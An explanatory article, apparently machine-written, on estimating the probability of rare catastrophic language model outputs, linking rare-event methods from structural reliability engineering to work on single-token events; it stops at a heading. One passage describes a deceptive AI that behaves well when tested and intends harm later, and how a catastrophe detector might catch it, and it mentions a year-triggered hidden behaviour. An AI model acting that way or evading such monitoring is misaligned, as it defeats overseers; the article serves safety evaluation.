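# Defining catastrophic language model outputs as events whose probability can be estimated

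## What turns a feared output into an event with a probability?

Low probability estimation means working out how often a machine learning model will behave in a specified way when the behaviour is too rare to find by running the model and counting. Its methods come from rare-event simulation, which physicists and structural engineers developed for questions such as how often a particle gets through a shield or a structure collapses. In the last few years, researchers have begun applying these methods to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

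Such small probabilities usually matter because language models handle so many messages. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a behaviour that occurred once in a million messages would turn up about 2,500 times a day, and one that occurred once in a billion would still turn up two or three times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical evaluation set before release at only hundreds to thousands of queries, so a model can pass every test its developer runs and still produce the behaviour every day after release.

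Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that inputs that almost never appeared in a model's training may also become common in use, especially when people search for them. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training, are one example.

### The formal problem

None of this arithmetic can start until someone says which outputs count. Wu and Hilton, working at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of making AI systems safe, write the problem with three ingredients: a distribution D from which inputs x come, a model M that turns an input into an output M(x), and a property C that returns 1 if the output has the feature in question and 0 if it does not. The quantity to estimate is

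P[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D.

The event is the set of outputs for which C returns 1. Its probability depends on C and D as well as the model, so a claim that "the model fails one time in a million" is incomplete without C and D.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. A setting called temperature controls how the program then chooses. At temperature 1 it draws a token at random according to those probabilities. At temperature 0 it always takes the token with the largest logit, which people call greedy or argmax decoding. The chosen token joins the text and the process repeats. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product. For an answer of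 three tokens to a prompt x,

p(y₁, y₂, y₃ | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂).

In principle, one could calculate the exact probability of any event by adding up these products over every answer in it, but in practice there are too many answers. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that GPT-2 Small, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about 10⁴⁷ possible outputs of just ten tokens.

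The randomness can come from the choice of prompt or from sampling the output, and papers differ in which they use. Wu and Hilton draw prompts at random and decode greedily, so each prompt has exactly one output and the probability is the share of prompts that lead to failure. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, do the same but use a second language model to turn random numbers into prompts. They warn that the resulting probabilities are controlled measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often users will encounter the behaviour.

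Other groups fix the prompt and let the output vary. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) took 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark and used a judge model, trained to rate answers, to decide which replies were harmful. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 replies per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0%. A test that checks only the greedy reply to each prompt cannot detect harmful replies that appear only under repeated sampling.

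Mathematically the settings are close relatives. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, remarked that one can treat the randomness of the sampling as some extra random bits in the input, after which the model is deterministic again. But the numbers answer different questions. One in a million over random prompts means that a few prompts fail every time. One in a million for a fixed prompt means that anyone who repeats this prompt often enough will see the failure. Real use mixes both kinds of chance. Jones and colleagues give each query its own elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled output shows the behaviour, and write the risk over n queries as

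1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

A million queries, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, produce one failure on average and have about a 63% chance of producing at least one. A single query with a one-in-a-hundred chance adds as much to the expected number of failures as ten thousand of those queries, so an average over all traffic can hide which queries carry most of the risk.

### Why counting fails, and what replaces it

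Naive sampling means drawing outputs from the model itself and reporting the fraction that fall in the event. (With random prompts, the draws are of prompts, and the same sums apply.) The variance of that fraction, as Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, recall, is p(1 − p)/n for an event of probability p and n draws. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives the relative standard error, which for small p is very nearly

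1/√(np).

The precision of the estimate depends only on the expected number of hits, np. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 hits, which requires about 10¹¹ draws if the event's probability is one in a billion. That is some forty days of ChatGPT's entire traffic to estimate the probability of one event.

With fewer draws, sampling usually gives no useful estimate. Suppose the true probability is 10⁻⁶ and we draw 65,536 samples. About 94% of the time, the output never appears. In most of the remaining cases it appears once, and the estimate is about fifteen times too high. A count of zero does put an upper bound on the probability, roughly 3/n at 95% confidence for n draws, but as Wu and Hilton note, we can't use it to distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰.

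Statisticians have two main remedies, and Bréhier (2015), in *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm*, dates both to the 1950s. Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, the proposal, in which the event is common, and then weights the draws to correct for the change. If the model gives an output probability p(y) and the proposal gives it q(y), each hit counts as p(y)/q(y) instead of 1, and each miss counts as 0. The estimate is the average over all draws. Suppose the event has probability 10⁻⁶, half of the proposal's draws land in it, and each of those carries a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁶. The expected average is then 10⁻⁶, and 100 draws give the 10% precision for which naive sampling would need a hundred million.

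Such a proposal is hard to find. For language models, Angell and colleagues push the model's internal activations in a harmful direction, while Yang and colleagues alter its weights. Either way, the proposal has to cover the event broadly. If it produces one style of failure often and another rarely, most runs will miss the second style and give an estimate that is too low, while an occasional run will sample it with an enormous weight and give one that is far too high. The ideal proposal is the model's own distribution restricted to the event, so it depends on C, and a proposal tuned to one definition may work poorly for a slightly different one. Liu and colleagues' method draws only from the original model and can reuse its samples when the definition changes, which they count as an advantage.

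Multilevel splitting breaks the small probability into a chain of larger ones. It needs a score s that rises as an output gets closer to failure, and a ladder of thresholds L₁ < L₂ < L₃ ending at the failure itself. Then

P[s ≥ L₃] = P[s ≥ L₁] · P[s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁] · P[s ≥ L₃ | s ≥ L₂].

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes an adaptive version that starts with a population of random samples and sets the first threshold from their scores. It discards the samples below the threshold and copies the survivors to refill the population. It then randomly perturbs the copies so that they differ but stay above the threshold, and the cycle repeats. If a tenth of the population survives each round, nine rounds reach a probability of one in a billion, and a thousand samples per round comes to about ten thousand samples in all. The computation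 needed is greater than this count suggests, because the perturbations take further runs of the model and copies of the same survivor resemble one another. The method also depends on a graded score, because a property that is only present or absent provides no intermediate thresholds.

With any of these methods, an estimate of 10⁻⁸ looks the same whether it is right or a thousand times too low, and Parulekar and Liu stress that some estimators fall to zero on the rarest events. Researchers therefore test the methods on events with a reference probability, which they have computed exactly or estimated with many more runs of the model. Wu and Hilton allowed each method 2¹⁶ runs (the 65,536 above) and obtained their reference values from 2³², about 4.3 billion. Even with that many runs, an event of probability 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times, so its reference value has a relative error near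 50%. The need for a reference also restricts testing mostly to small models and to events that a computer can check billions of times, and the failures people fear most seldom meet those conditions.

### The catastrophe detector

The formal problem takes C as given. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* illustrates where C might come from with an imagined AI engineering assistant that reads a project description and suggests an action. The assistant is meant never to suggest something like a doomsday device, so C is a "catastrophe detector", a program that examines the suggested action and reports whether it would cause large-scale harm. A catastrophe here is behaviour that must never occur in the real world, such as destroying all life on Earth. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is undesirable but doesn't meet that standard.

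The proposal assumes that the detector has a reasonable chance of catching everything the assistant might produce that people would call a catastrophe, and that it is possible to build a useful assistant that almost never sets it off. It also assumes that developers can afford to run the detector during training, but that it is too expensive to run on every output afterwards. If they could check every output, they could block whatever the detector flagged and would have no need to estimate a probability.

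The first assumption can be relaxed considerably. The Center mainly worries about a deceptive system that behaves well while it believes it is being tested and intends to do harm later. Such a system should occasionally slip, and so trigger the detector more often than an honest one. A detector that catches only a fraction of catastrophes gives too low a probability but may still distinguish the two. It fails if it has no chance of recognising some catastrophic actions and the system knows which ones. The second assumption fails if harmless but odd actions set off the detector more often than deceptive systems slip, because honest and deceptive systems then look alike. Wu and Hilton conclude that when the test inputs range very widely, catastrophe must be defined as something a model could not trigger by accident.

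The default design the Center suggests is a weaker AI system that people already trust, which has more time to think than the assistant, can question it, and is instructed to flag whatever it does not understand. This instruction makes missed catastrophes less likely but false alarms more likely, so the two assumptions conflict. The Center says nobody yet knows how to build a detector that satisfies both, and it has given the problem low priority because it expects estimation to be harder. That may be reasonable for a theory group, but a good estimate of the wrong event's probability is not much use to anyone who wants to act on it. Hilton grants that defining the catastrophe remains a problem even if someone solves estimation.

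### What to ask of a definition

It helps to separate three qualities that one would like C to have.

One requirement is that the event be crisp, meaning that a fixed rule decides whether an output counts and gives the same answer whenever anyone applies it to the same output. A formal definition can still fail to be crisp if applying it involves randomness. Wu and Hilton suggest that one could define "the model writes buggy code" as the event that GPT-4, shown the code and asked whether it contains bugs, ends its reply with YES. If GPT-4 samples its reply, its answer for the same program may change from one run to the next, so there is no definite set of outputs whose probability can be measured.

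Multilevel splitting needs a measure of nearness to failure, and such a measure also makes good proposals much easier to find. Reliability engineers get it from the definition of failure, through a limit-state function whose value shows how far a system is from failing. The measure can also be separate from the definition. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) distinguish the quantity being studied from the quantity that steers the sampling, which may be a stand-in that is easier to compute.

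Last, the event should match the intended event, which is the set of outputs that actually show the harm one cares about.

A definition can have some of these properties without the others. Eshra and colleagues count the tokens a model generates and call it a failure when the count reaches a threshold. Their rule is precise and every output has a measurable distance from the threshold, but the only harm it matches is wasted computation. Yang and colleagues mention an agent that issues a combination of commands that deletes important data. This definition matches the harm very closely, and given a list of the important files, one could check a log of the commands to determine whether it happened. But a yes-or-no result doesn't distinguish an agent that is one command away from deleting the data from one that is doing its job.

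Jones and colleagues considered three ways to define one harm, a model explaining how to make a dangerous substance such as chlorine gas. The first was the probability of one specific sentence of instructions, which takes a single pass through the model to compute but ignores every other way of giving the same help. The second was the probability of a revealing keyword at the right point in that sentence, which takes equally little computation but assumes that an attacker can write the beginning of the model's answer. The third was to sample whole answers and check whether the keyword appears anywhere. This comes closest to what they wanted to measure, but it takes far more computation and still counts answers that name the ingredient only to warn against it. They used the first two definitions for most of their experiments.

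## How does a limit-state threshold define failure?

To build a limit-state function, structural engineers compare the load on a structure with the resistance it can offer. Both depend on uncertain quantities, such as wave height or the strength of the steel, which we can collect in a list x. Hall and Lawry (2001), in *Imprecise Probabilities of Engineering System Failure*, write failure as the event that resistance is no greater than load, or in general as

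g(x) ≤ 0,

where g is the limit-state function. In the simplest case g is resistance minus load, so its value is the margin that remains before failure.

A structure can fail in this sense without collapsing. *Principles of limit state design*, from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), separates ultimate limit states, which concern the most a structure can carry or deform, from serviceability limit states, which concern normal use. A floor that sags until the doors jam has passed a serviceability limit even though it is still standing. Most structures can fail in several ways, each with its own g.

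Suppose a beam's resistance is normally distributed with mean 100 and standard deviation 8, in some unit of force. The load on it is independent and normal with mean 52.5 and standard deviation 6. The margin, resistance minus load, is then normal with mean 47.5 and standard deviation √(8² + 6²) = 10. The beam fails if the margin is below zero, which is 4.75 standard deviations below its mean. The probability of this is Φ(−4.75), or about 1.02 × 10⁻⁶, where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most z.

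The number 4.75 is the beam's reliability index, β. For any failure probability P, JCSS's *Reliability Analysis Principles* sets β = −Φ⁻¹(P), so the index expresses the same probability on a more convenient scale. An index of 3.09 corresponds to a failure probability of one in a thousand, and an index of 6 to about one in a billion.

### A benchmark with an exact answer

The beam has two uncertain inputs, but the same calculation works for any number n. Let x₁, …, xₙ be independent standard normal variables and let

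g(x) = b − (x₁ + … + xₙ)/√n.

The sum of the inputs has variance n, so dividing it by √n gives a standard normal variable Z, however many inputs there are. Since g is at or below zero exactly when Z is at least b,

P[g(x) ≤ 0] = P[Z ≥ b] = Φ(−b).

At b = 4.75, the failure probability is about one in a million, the same as for the beam. The threshold b is also the reliability index, the shortest distance from the origin to the surface where g = 0. Researchers can choose b to set whatever failure probability they want to test.

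They can also raise n, the number of inputs, without losing the exact answer. This matters because a grid, the obvious alternative to sampling, becomes impractical with many inputs. A grid with ten points along each axis has 100 points for two inputs and 10¹⁰⁰⁰ for a thousand. Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, notes that a thousand inputs is not unusual in reliability problems, such as when engineers divide an earthquake's shaking into short time steps.

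### Reaching one in a million in six steps

Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced subset simulation in 2001 to estimate the reliability of structures such as tall buildings and bridges in earthquakes. It is a form of multilevel splitting that uses g as the score. With b = 4.75 and 1,000 samples per level, a run starts by drawing 1,000 random points and computing g for each. It keeps the 100 points with the lowest values and sets the first threshold just above them. That threshold will be close to 3.47, because Z exceeds 1.28 one time in ten.

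Each survivor then starts a chain of nine new points. To make a new point, the program proposes a random nudge to each coordinate. It accepts each nudge with probability min(1, φ(new)/φ(old)), where φ is the standard normal density, so the points still follow the input distribution. If the new point has g above the threshold, the program discards it and counts the old point again. The program now has 1,000 points with g ≤ 3.47, and it sorts them and repeats the procedure. With exact thresholds, the levels would be as follows.

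| Level | g at or below | Z at or above | Chance of reaching it from the level before | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.47 | 1.28 | 0.1 | 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | 2.42 | 2.33 | 0.1 | 10⁻² |
| 3 | 1.66 | 3.09 | 0.1 | 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 1.03 | 3.72 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 0.49 | 4.26 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 6 | 0 | 4.75 | 0.102 | 1.02 × 10⁻⁶ |

The first level requires 1,000 evaluations of g, and each of the next five sets of points requires 900, for a total of 5,500. With the same number of draws, naive sampling has about a 1 in 180 chance of producing at least one failure.

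An actual run must estimate the thresholds, so its answer will be somewhat off. Zuev tested much rarer failures. With two inputs and a true probability of 10⁻¹⁰, one run of 9,100 samples gave 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁰. With a thousand inputs and a true probability of 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁰, 100 runs of about 30,000 samples each gave an average of 1.18 × 10⁻¹⁰. The individual estimates had a standard deviation of 74% of their mean, so a single run gives little more than the order of magnitude. Naive sampling would need around 10¹⁰ draws to match that accuracy.

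### A correct verdict with a misleading ranking

The sign of g determines unambiguously whether a point has failed, and a long enough run of naive sampling can estimate a reference probability even when no formula exists. The size of g also ranks the points that have not failed, and subset simulation depends on that ranking at every level.

The function g can classify every outcome correctly and still rank the near misses wrongly. Failure depends only on where g crosses zero, so many different functions define the same failure but order the near misses differently. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, give an example with two standard normal inputs, in which the system fails if the first reaches 4 or the second reaches 5. Failures from the first input make up about 99% of the total failure probability. Their reference value for it,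 from 10⁸ evaluations of g, is 3.19 × 10⁻⁵. That many evaluations produce about 3,200 failures, so the relative error is under 2%.

But their g falls steeply at first as the second input rises. It is 0.5 at (3.5, 0), half a standard deviation from failure, and only 0.3 at (0, 2), three standard deviations from failure. Subset simulation therefore selects the second point over the first. In a typical run with 500 samples per level, all the points were moving toward the less likely failure from the second level onward. A run that finds only that failure should return about Φ(−5), or 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, which is roughly 110 times too low.

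The average estimate over 10,000 such runs was 3.23 × 10⁻⁵, which is almost exactly right because a minority of runs came out far too high. The typical error of a single run (the root mean square on a logarithmic scale) was 1.89 orders of magnitude. Someone who can do only one run would see no sign of this error.

Kanjilal and Bect's remedy divides the directions leading out from the origin into bins and gives each bin its own thresholds, so that a steep fall in one direction cannot leave the other bins without samples. The typical error dropped to 0.50 orders of magnitude when the bins kept the two kinds of failure mostly apart, but stayed at 1.88 when the bins left them competing. The method therefore works best for someone who already has some idea of where the failures lie. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017) argues more generally that subset simulation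 relies on non-obvious assumptions about the shape of the failure region, and calls for ways to check them.

In some engineering problems, the performance function g returns only "failure" or "safe", so samples cannot be ranked by how close they are to failure. *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) treats this case, and has to assume that the failures are not scattered over too many tiny separate regions. Methods that follow the slope of g also need more than a yes-or-no result. *Stein Variational Rare Event Simulation* (2023) replaces the yes-or-no indicator with a smooth function of g, because the indicator is flat almost everywhere and so gives samples no direction to move.

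### An early transfer to neural networks

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, carried the threshold form over to neural networks several years before the present work on language models. One of their events was that a small random change to an image alters the label a classifier gives it. If c is the label of the original image, their score is

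s(x) = (largest logit among the other labels) − (logit of c),

and the event is s(x) ≥ 0. Apart from the reversed sign this is a limit-state function. It is crisp and graded, and it takes one pass through the network to compute. What it measures is a changed label, which is a mistake only if the original label was right and the altered image still shows the same thing.

With neural networks, unlike the linear benchmark, the probability of a violation may be exactly zero. Multilevel splitting would then keep raising its threshold forever, so Webb and colleagues made the program stop and report zero once its running estimate fell below a chosen minimum.

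The researchers tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, with 500 properties that the network might violate. The network was small enough for formal verification, which proved that 172 of the properties could be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172. Naive sampling with 10¹⁰ draws missed 8 of the rarest, even though each run took about three minutes, compared with three seconds for splitting. Formal verification can establish only whether a violation's probability is zero, so the researchers used naive sampling to check the estimated probabilities of the more common violations.

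Their largest network had about two million parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B has about 4,000 times as many. Parulekar and Liu have since applied splitting to the internal activations of small language models, using a similar gap between logits as the score.

### The function is itself a model

Engineering failures can also be hard to define precisely, though they may seem crisp next to language model failures. In the linear benchmark, g is correct by definition, but for a real structure engineers have to work out g from theory, experiments and judgement, and they may get it wrong.

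Small errors change the failure probability by a larger proportion when failures are rare. If the true threshold in the benchmark is 4.65 instead of 4.75, a difference of about 2%, the failure probability rises by 63%. The same shift of 0.1 at b = 2 raises it by only 26%. *Error analysis for probabilities of rare events with approximate models* (2020) derives bounds on the relative error in the failure probability when a numerical approximation replaces g, including the case of a linear g. These bounds cover errors in solving the equations, but not errors in how the equations describe the structure.

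Hall and Lawry use a sea dike on the Frisian coast of the Netherlands to show how large that second kind of error can be. The formula for g compares the height of the waves with what the concrete blocks on the dike's slope can withstand, and it includes a number M to allow for the formula's inaccuracy. The conventional analysis treats M as a normal variable and gives a failure probability of 9 × 10⁻⁴ a year. When Hall and Lawry instead gave M and the dike's dimensions and materials only as ranges, that probability became an interval from 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻³, with most of the width due to M.

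They then dropped the formula and kept only the assumption that higher waves relative to the blocks make failure more likely, along with a similar assumption about the slope and the steepness of the waves. The site had ten relevant measurements. For this comparison, the conventional estimate of the failure probability was 2 × 10⁻⁴, while their interval ran from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.87. Much of the evidence did not determine whether given conditions would cause failure. Setting that part aside gave 2 × 10⁻⁴ again, while splitting it equally between "failed" and "not failed" gave 0.43. Computing the conventional g more precisely would not reveal this uncertainty.

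Failure may also be gradual. *The variance-based importance measure analysis of the fuzzy failure criterion* gives wear, fatigue and corrosion as cases in which a structure passes from safe to failed without a sharp boundary. Some engineers therefore replace the surface g = 0 with a zone. In *Fuzzy reliability analysis of structures by using the method of fuzzy optimization*, each point in the zone counts as failure to some degree, which we can write as a number μ between 0 and 1. The usual extension of the failure probability is then the average of μ over the random inputs.

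In the linear benchmark, suppose μ rises linearly from 0 at g = 0.5 to 1 at g = 0. The average of μ is then about 4.2 × 10⁻⁶, four times the probability under a crisp threshold, because states just short of complete failure are much more common than complete failure. Zadeh, in *Fuzzy Set Theory and Probability Theory*, recalls a 1966 suggestion to interpret a degree of membership as a conditional probability. μ could then be the probability that an inspector who sees the structure in a given state will call it failed.

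Hall and Lawry agree that the line between failed and not failed is "seldom as crisp" as a limit-state function suggests, but they report that fuzzy failure levels never gained general acceptance, because it is hard to say what the levels should be. Engineers have sharp definitions of failure partly because the committees that write building codes negotiate a crisp boundary, which designers then use to make decisions.

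The resulting probabilities are also partly a matter of convention. JCSS's *Reliability* calls for calculations with standardised types of distribution, and JCSS describes the results as degrees of belief, not necessarily observable frequencies. Standardisation makes designs comparable, but the calculated figure doesn't forecast how many structures will fall down. The targets in JCSS's *Target Reliability* apply to structures as designed, not as built, and exclude failures due to human error or ignorance. The probability a designer calculates for a bridge therefore doesn't cover a collapse caused by a contractor leaving out some of the steel.

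## What is measured when the event is a single token?

For a language model, the closest thing to a crisp engineering failure is the output of one chosen token. Wu and Hilton built the founding study of low probability estimation in language models on this event, and presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. With random inputs and greedy decoding, the quantity to estimate is the probability that the next token is a target t,

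P[M(x) = t], with x drawn from D.

They stop the model after one token, so that token is the whole output and no one has to judge what it means.

### Six thousand small events

The models are tiny transformers with one, two and four layers, where a layer is one round of processing applied to the text. Llama-3.1-8B, by comparison, has 32 layers. Parulekar and Liu, who reused the models, report that each has a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, represents a position in the text with 512 numbers, and was trained on web pages and computer code.

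Wu and Hilton wrote eight recipes for random inputs. One produces strings of hexadecimal characters. Another starts with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and continues in capitals and punctuation. Two use tokens from Python code, one ending with a colon and the other starting with "if". The rest produce English words, Spanish tokens, the run-together capitalised names that programmers use, and a prompt that sets up a pattern for the model to continue. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four of the recipes and tried the other four only at the end, to avoid tuning the methods to the test.

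Within a recipe, the program draws each token independently of the others. The "English" inputs are therefore jumbles, one of which begins "ating. is invent School not found from". *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of the study, calls independent sampling a pretty restrictive choice, though one of the study's methods requires it. A probability in this benchmark is the share of such jumbles that lead to the target, so it is weak evidence of how often the token would follow text that people write.

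For each model and recipe, Wu and Hilton picked 256 targets at random from the tokens with reference probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The hexadecimal recipe had only 159 such tokens on the two-layer model and 135 on the four-layer model, so the benchmark has 5,926 events in total. The 2³² random inputs behind each reference value include about 43,000 hits for a target at the top of the range and about four for one at the bottom.

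With the budget of about 2¹⁶ runs per target, naive sampling has slightly less than a 50% chance of producing the most common targets at least once. For the rarest targets, the chance is about 1 in 15,000.

### The margin as a limit state

The event is binary, but on every run the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, including a target that loses. We can therefore define a margin,

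m(x) = (logit of t) − (largest logit among the other tokens).

Ignoring ties, the model outputs t exactly when the margin m(x) is above zero, so −m(x) is a limit-state function. If the target's logit is 3 and the highest other logit is 12, the margin is −9. An input that changes these logits to 8 and 9 has a margin of −1, which is much closer to the event, although the model outputs another token in both cases.

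The simplest of Wu and Hilton's four methods, Gaussian Logit Difference, essentially repeats the beam calculation. It records the margin on random inputs and fits a normal distribution to it. If the margin averaged −9.5 with a standard deviation of 2, the estimate would be Φ(−4.75), or about one in a million. This assumes that the normal distribution still fits almost five standard deviations from the mean, where there are no observations.

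Quadratic Logit Decomposition makes more use of the geometry. In its last step, the model computes each token's logit by combining its final activation, a vector of 512 numbers, with a fixed vector for that token. The target has the highest logit if the activation satisfies 48,261 linear inequalities, one for each other token. The region where they all hold is convex, so if two activations produce the target, every activation on the straight line between them does too. The activations of all inputs that produce the target therefore lie in one connected region, even if the inputs have nothing obvious in common as text.

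The method collects activations from n random inputs and splits each into a component along one chosen direction and a remainder, so that the two are uncorrelated. It then combines every component with every remainder to make n² synthetic activations, and reports the share that falls in the target's region. With n = 65,536, this would give 4.3 billion combinations, as many as the inputs used to compute a reference value. The counting is fast because the region is convex. For any given remainder, a line in the chosen direction crosses the region in at most one unbroken stretch, so the program can sort the components once and look up how many fall within that stretch.

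Wu and Hilton rescale the activations to have the same spread in every direction, then find the shortest vector that makes the model output t. They use that vector's direction as the chosen direction. Its length corresponds to the reliability index, which in the linear benchmark was the shortest distance from the origin to failure.

The method can fail because the component and the remainder can be uncorrelated without being independent. Suppose the model outputs the target token only when both are unusual, and each is unusual on one input in a thousand. A thousand inputs will contain about one unusual component and one unusual remainder, so pairing every component with every remainder gives about one hit in a million pairs. That estimate is correct if the two are independent. But the true probability is one in a thousand if they are always unusual on the same inputs, and zero if they never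 are. Parulekar and Liu found that the method overestimates the probability, most of all for the rarest targets.

In Parulekar and Liu's own splitting method, the last threshold is m = 0, and the samples are activations, which a program can move by small amounts in any direction. To keep the samples realistic, they fit a distribution of activations with heavier tails than a normal distribution. When they tried a normal distribution instead, the loss in their tuning runs was typically about five times higher. However, an activation that the sampler reaches may not correspond to any sequence of tokens. The event is still defined by the same rule, but the method estimates its probability under the fitted distribution, which only approximates the distribution of activations that D produces.

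### Searching through text

Even replacing a single token in a text can greatly raise or lower the margin. If any token can appear in any position, an input of 20 tokens also has close to a million neighbours that differ from it in one token, nearly fifteen times the number of runs in the budget.

Wu and Hilton's two importance sampling methods address this with gradients, which estimate how much the target's logit would change if the token at a given position were replaced with another. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling averages these estimates over many inputs to give each possible token at each position a score s. It multiplies the token's original probability by e^(s/T), where T controls how strongly the scores count, then rescales the probabilities at each position to sum to one. At T = 1, the probability of a token with a score of 2 rises by a factor of about 7.4 relative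 to that of a token with a score of 0.

This method still draws each position independently, so it handles combinations of tokens badly. ARC gives the example of a target whose logit is high only when the last two tokens of the input are the same. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling is meant for such cases. It weights whole inputs in proportion to e^(logit of t/T) and explores them by a random walk that replaces one token at a time, using gradients to suggest promising replacements. Both methods use the target's logit rather than the margin, so they may waste samples on inputs that raise a rival's logit even more.

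The two search methods beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which beat Gaussian Logit Difference. Gaussian Logit Difference was barely better than giving every target the same well-chosen constant. Of the two searches, the independent-token method did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones, probably because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens. The ranking varied a fair amount between recipes and also depends on how one scores an estimate of zero.

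The researchers had hoped for a different result, since they were more interested in methods that extrapolate from activations. They argue that those methods are still worth pursuing because a search can only count what it finds. For example, a model might output the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is computationally infeasible, so a search would give an estimate of zero. Treating the hash as random gives a good estimate, 2⁻²⁵⁶, without any search. Hilton has used a more worrying example, a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

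Searches already have trouble with ordinary tokens. Parulekar and Liu report that on the rarest targets in the benchmark, both searches often found no triggering input and returned zero. In *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, Cao, Betancourt and colleagues sped up the random walk by adding a quick test that discards poor replacements before running the full model. This cut the running time by 16.4% on the one-layer model with comparable accuracy. On GPT-2, though, both the original and the faster version gave estimates far from the reference values. Cao and colleagues suspect that with 2¹⁶ runs the walk rarely reaches the inputs that matter. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is very small by current standards, so the ranking on one- to four-layer models may be a poor guide to the models people use now.

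### A token anywhere in the continuation

Yang and colleagues also define events by a single token, but they fix a prompt, such as "Once upon a time", and sample a continuation of L tokens. Their Token Presence event occurs if the target token v appears at least once in the continuation.

A token's probability under greedy decoding can differ greatly from its probability of appearing in a sampled continuation. If a token has a 1% probability after any text, but some other token is always more likely, greedy decoding never produces it, so its probability in Wu and Hilton's sense is zero. In a sampled continuation of 50 tokens, it appears with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%.

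Token Presence also has a reference estimator that needs no hits. If the target appears at all, it appears for the first time at exactly one position. The probability of the event is therefore the sum, over all L positions, of the probability that the first appearance happens there. Write y₍<ℓ₎ for the tokens before position ℓ. If v is already among them, position ℓ cannot be its first appearance and contributes nothing. If it is not, the chance of a first appearance at ℓ is p(v | y₍<ℓ₎), which the model computes anyway in order to choose its next token. Averaging over sampled continuations gives

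P[v appears] = E[ Σ p(v | y₍<ℓ₎) · 1(v not in y₍<ℓ₎) ],

where the sum runs over ℓ = 1, …, L and 1(…) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Without that condition, the formula would give the expected number of appearances, which is too high for any token that tends to repeat.

Suppose a toy model has only three tokens, A, B and the target v, and let L = 3. The target has probability 0.001 at the start, 0.002 after an A and 0.010 after a B, and A and B split the remaining probability equally. Only the first two sampled tokens affect the sum, so we can list every case.

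| First two tokens | Share of continuations | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 24.9% | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| A, B | 24.9% | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| B, A | 24.7% | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.013 |
| B, B | 24.7% | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.021 |
| A, v | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.003 |
| B, v | 0.5% | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.011 |
| v, anything | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |

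Weighting each sum by its share gives 0.01295. Subtracting the probability of three tokens without a v from 1 gives the same value. Nearly all continuations contain no target, but each of them still contributes a value close to this probability. Reaching a relative standard error of 10% takes about 20 continuations with this estimator and about 7,600 with counting.

The reduction in samples is far larger for real models. Yang and colleagues sampled 1,024,000 continuations for each combination of model and length. Their rarest GPT-2 target, the token "ThumbnailImage" in continuations of 50 tokens, has a reference probability of 3.97 × 10⁻⁹ with a relative standard error of 0.74%. Counting occurrences of the token would take about 4.6 trillion continuations to reach the same precision. For the larger Gemma-2 model, the relative standard error was 1.32% on a target with probability 1.08 × 10⁻⁹.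 The same continuations can also be used for every token in the vocabulary, because the model computes all their probabilities at each step. Computing the reference probabilities took only about 3% of the computation in their Token Presence experiments.

Wu and Hilton could not have used this shortcut because they used greedy decoding. Under greedy decoding, an input either produces the target or does not, so there is no small probability to record for an input that fails to produce it.

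With this shortcut, estimating Token Presence doesn't require a rare-event method. Yang and colleagues therefore use it only for the reference values and make every method they test rely on the yes-or-no result, as it would have to for most other events. Token Presence thus serves the same purpose as the linear benchmark in engineering.

### The filtering objection

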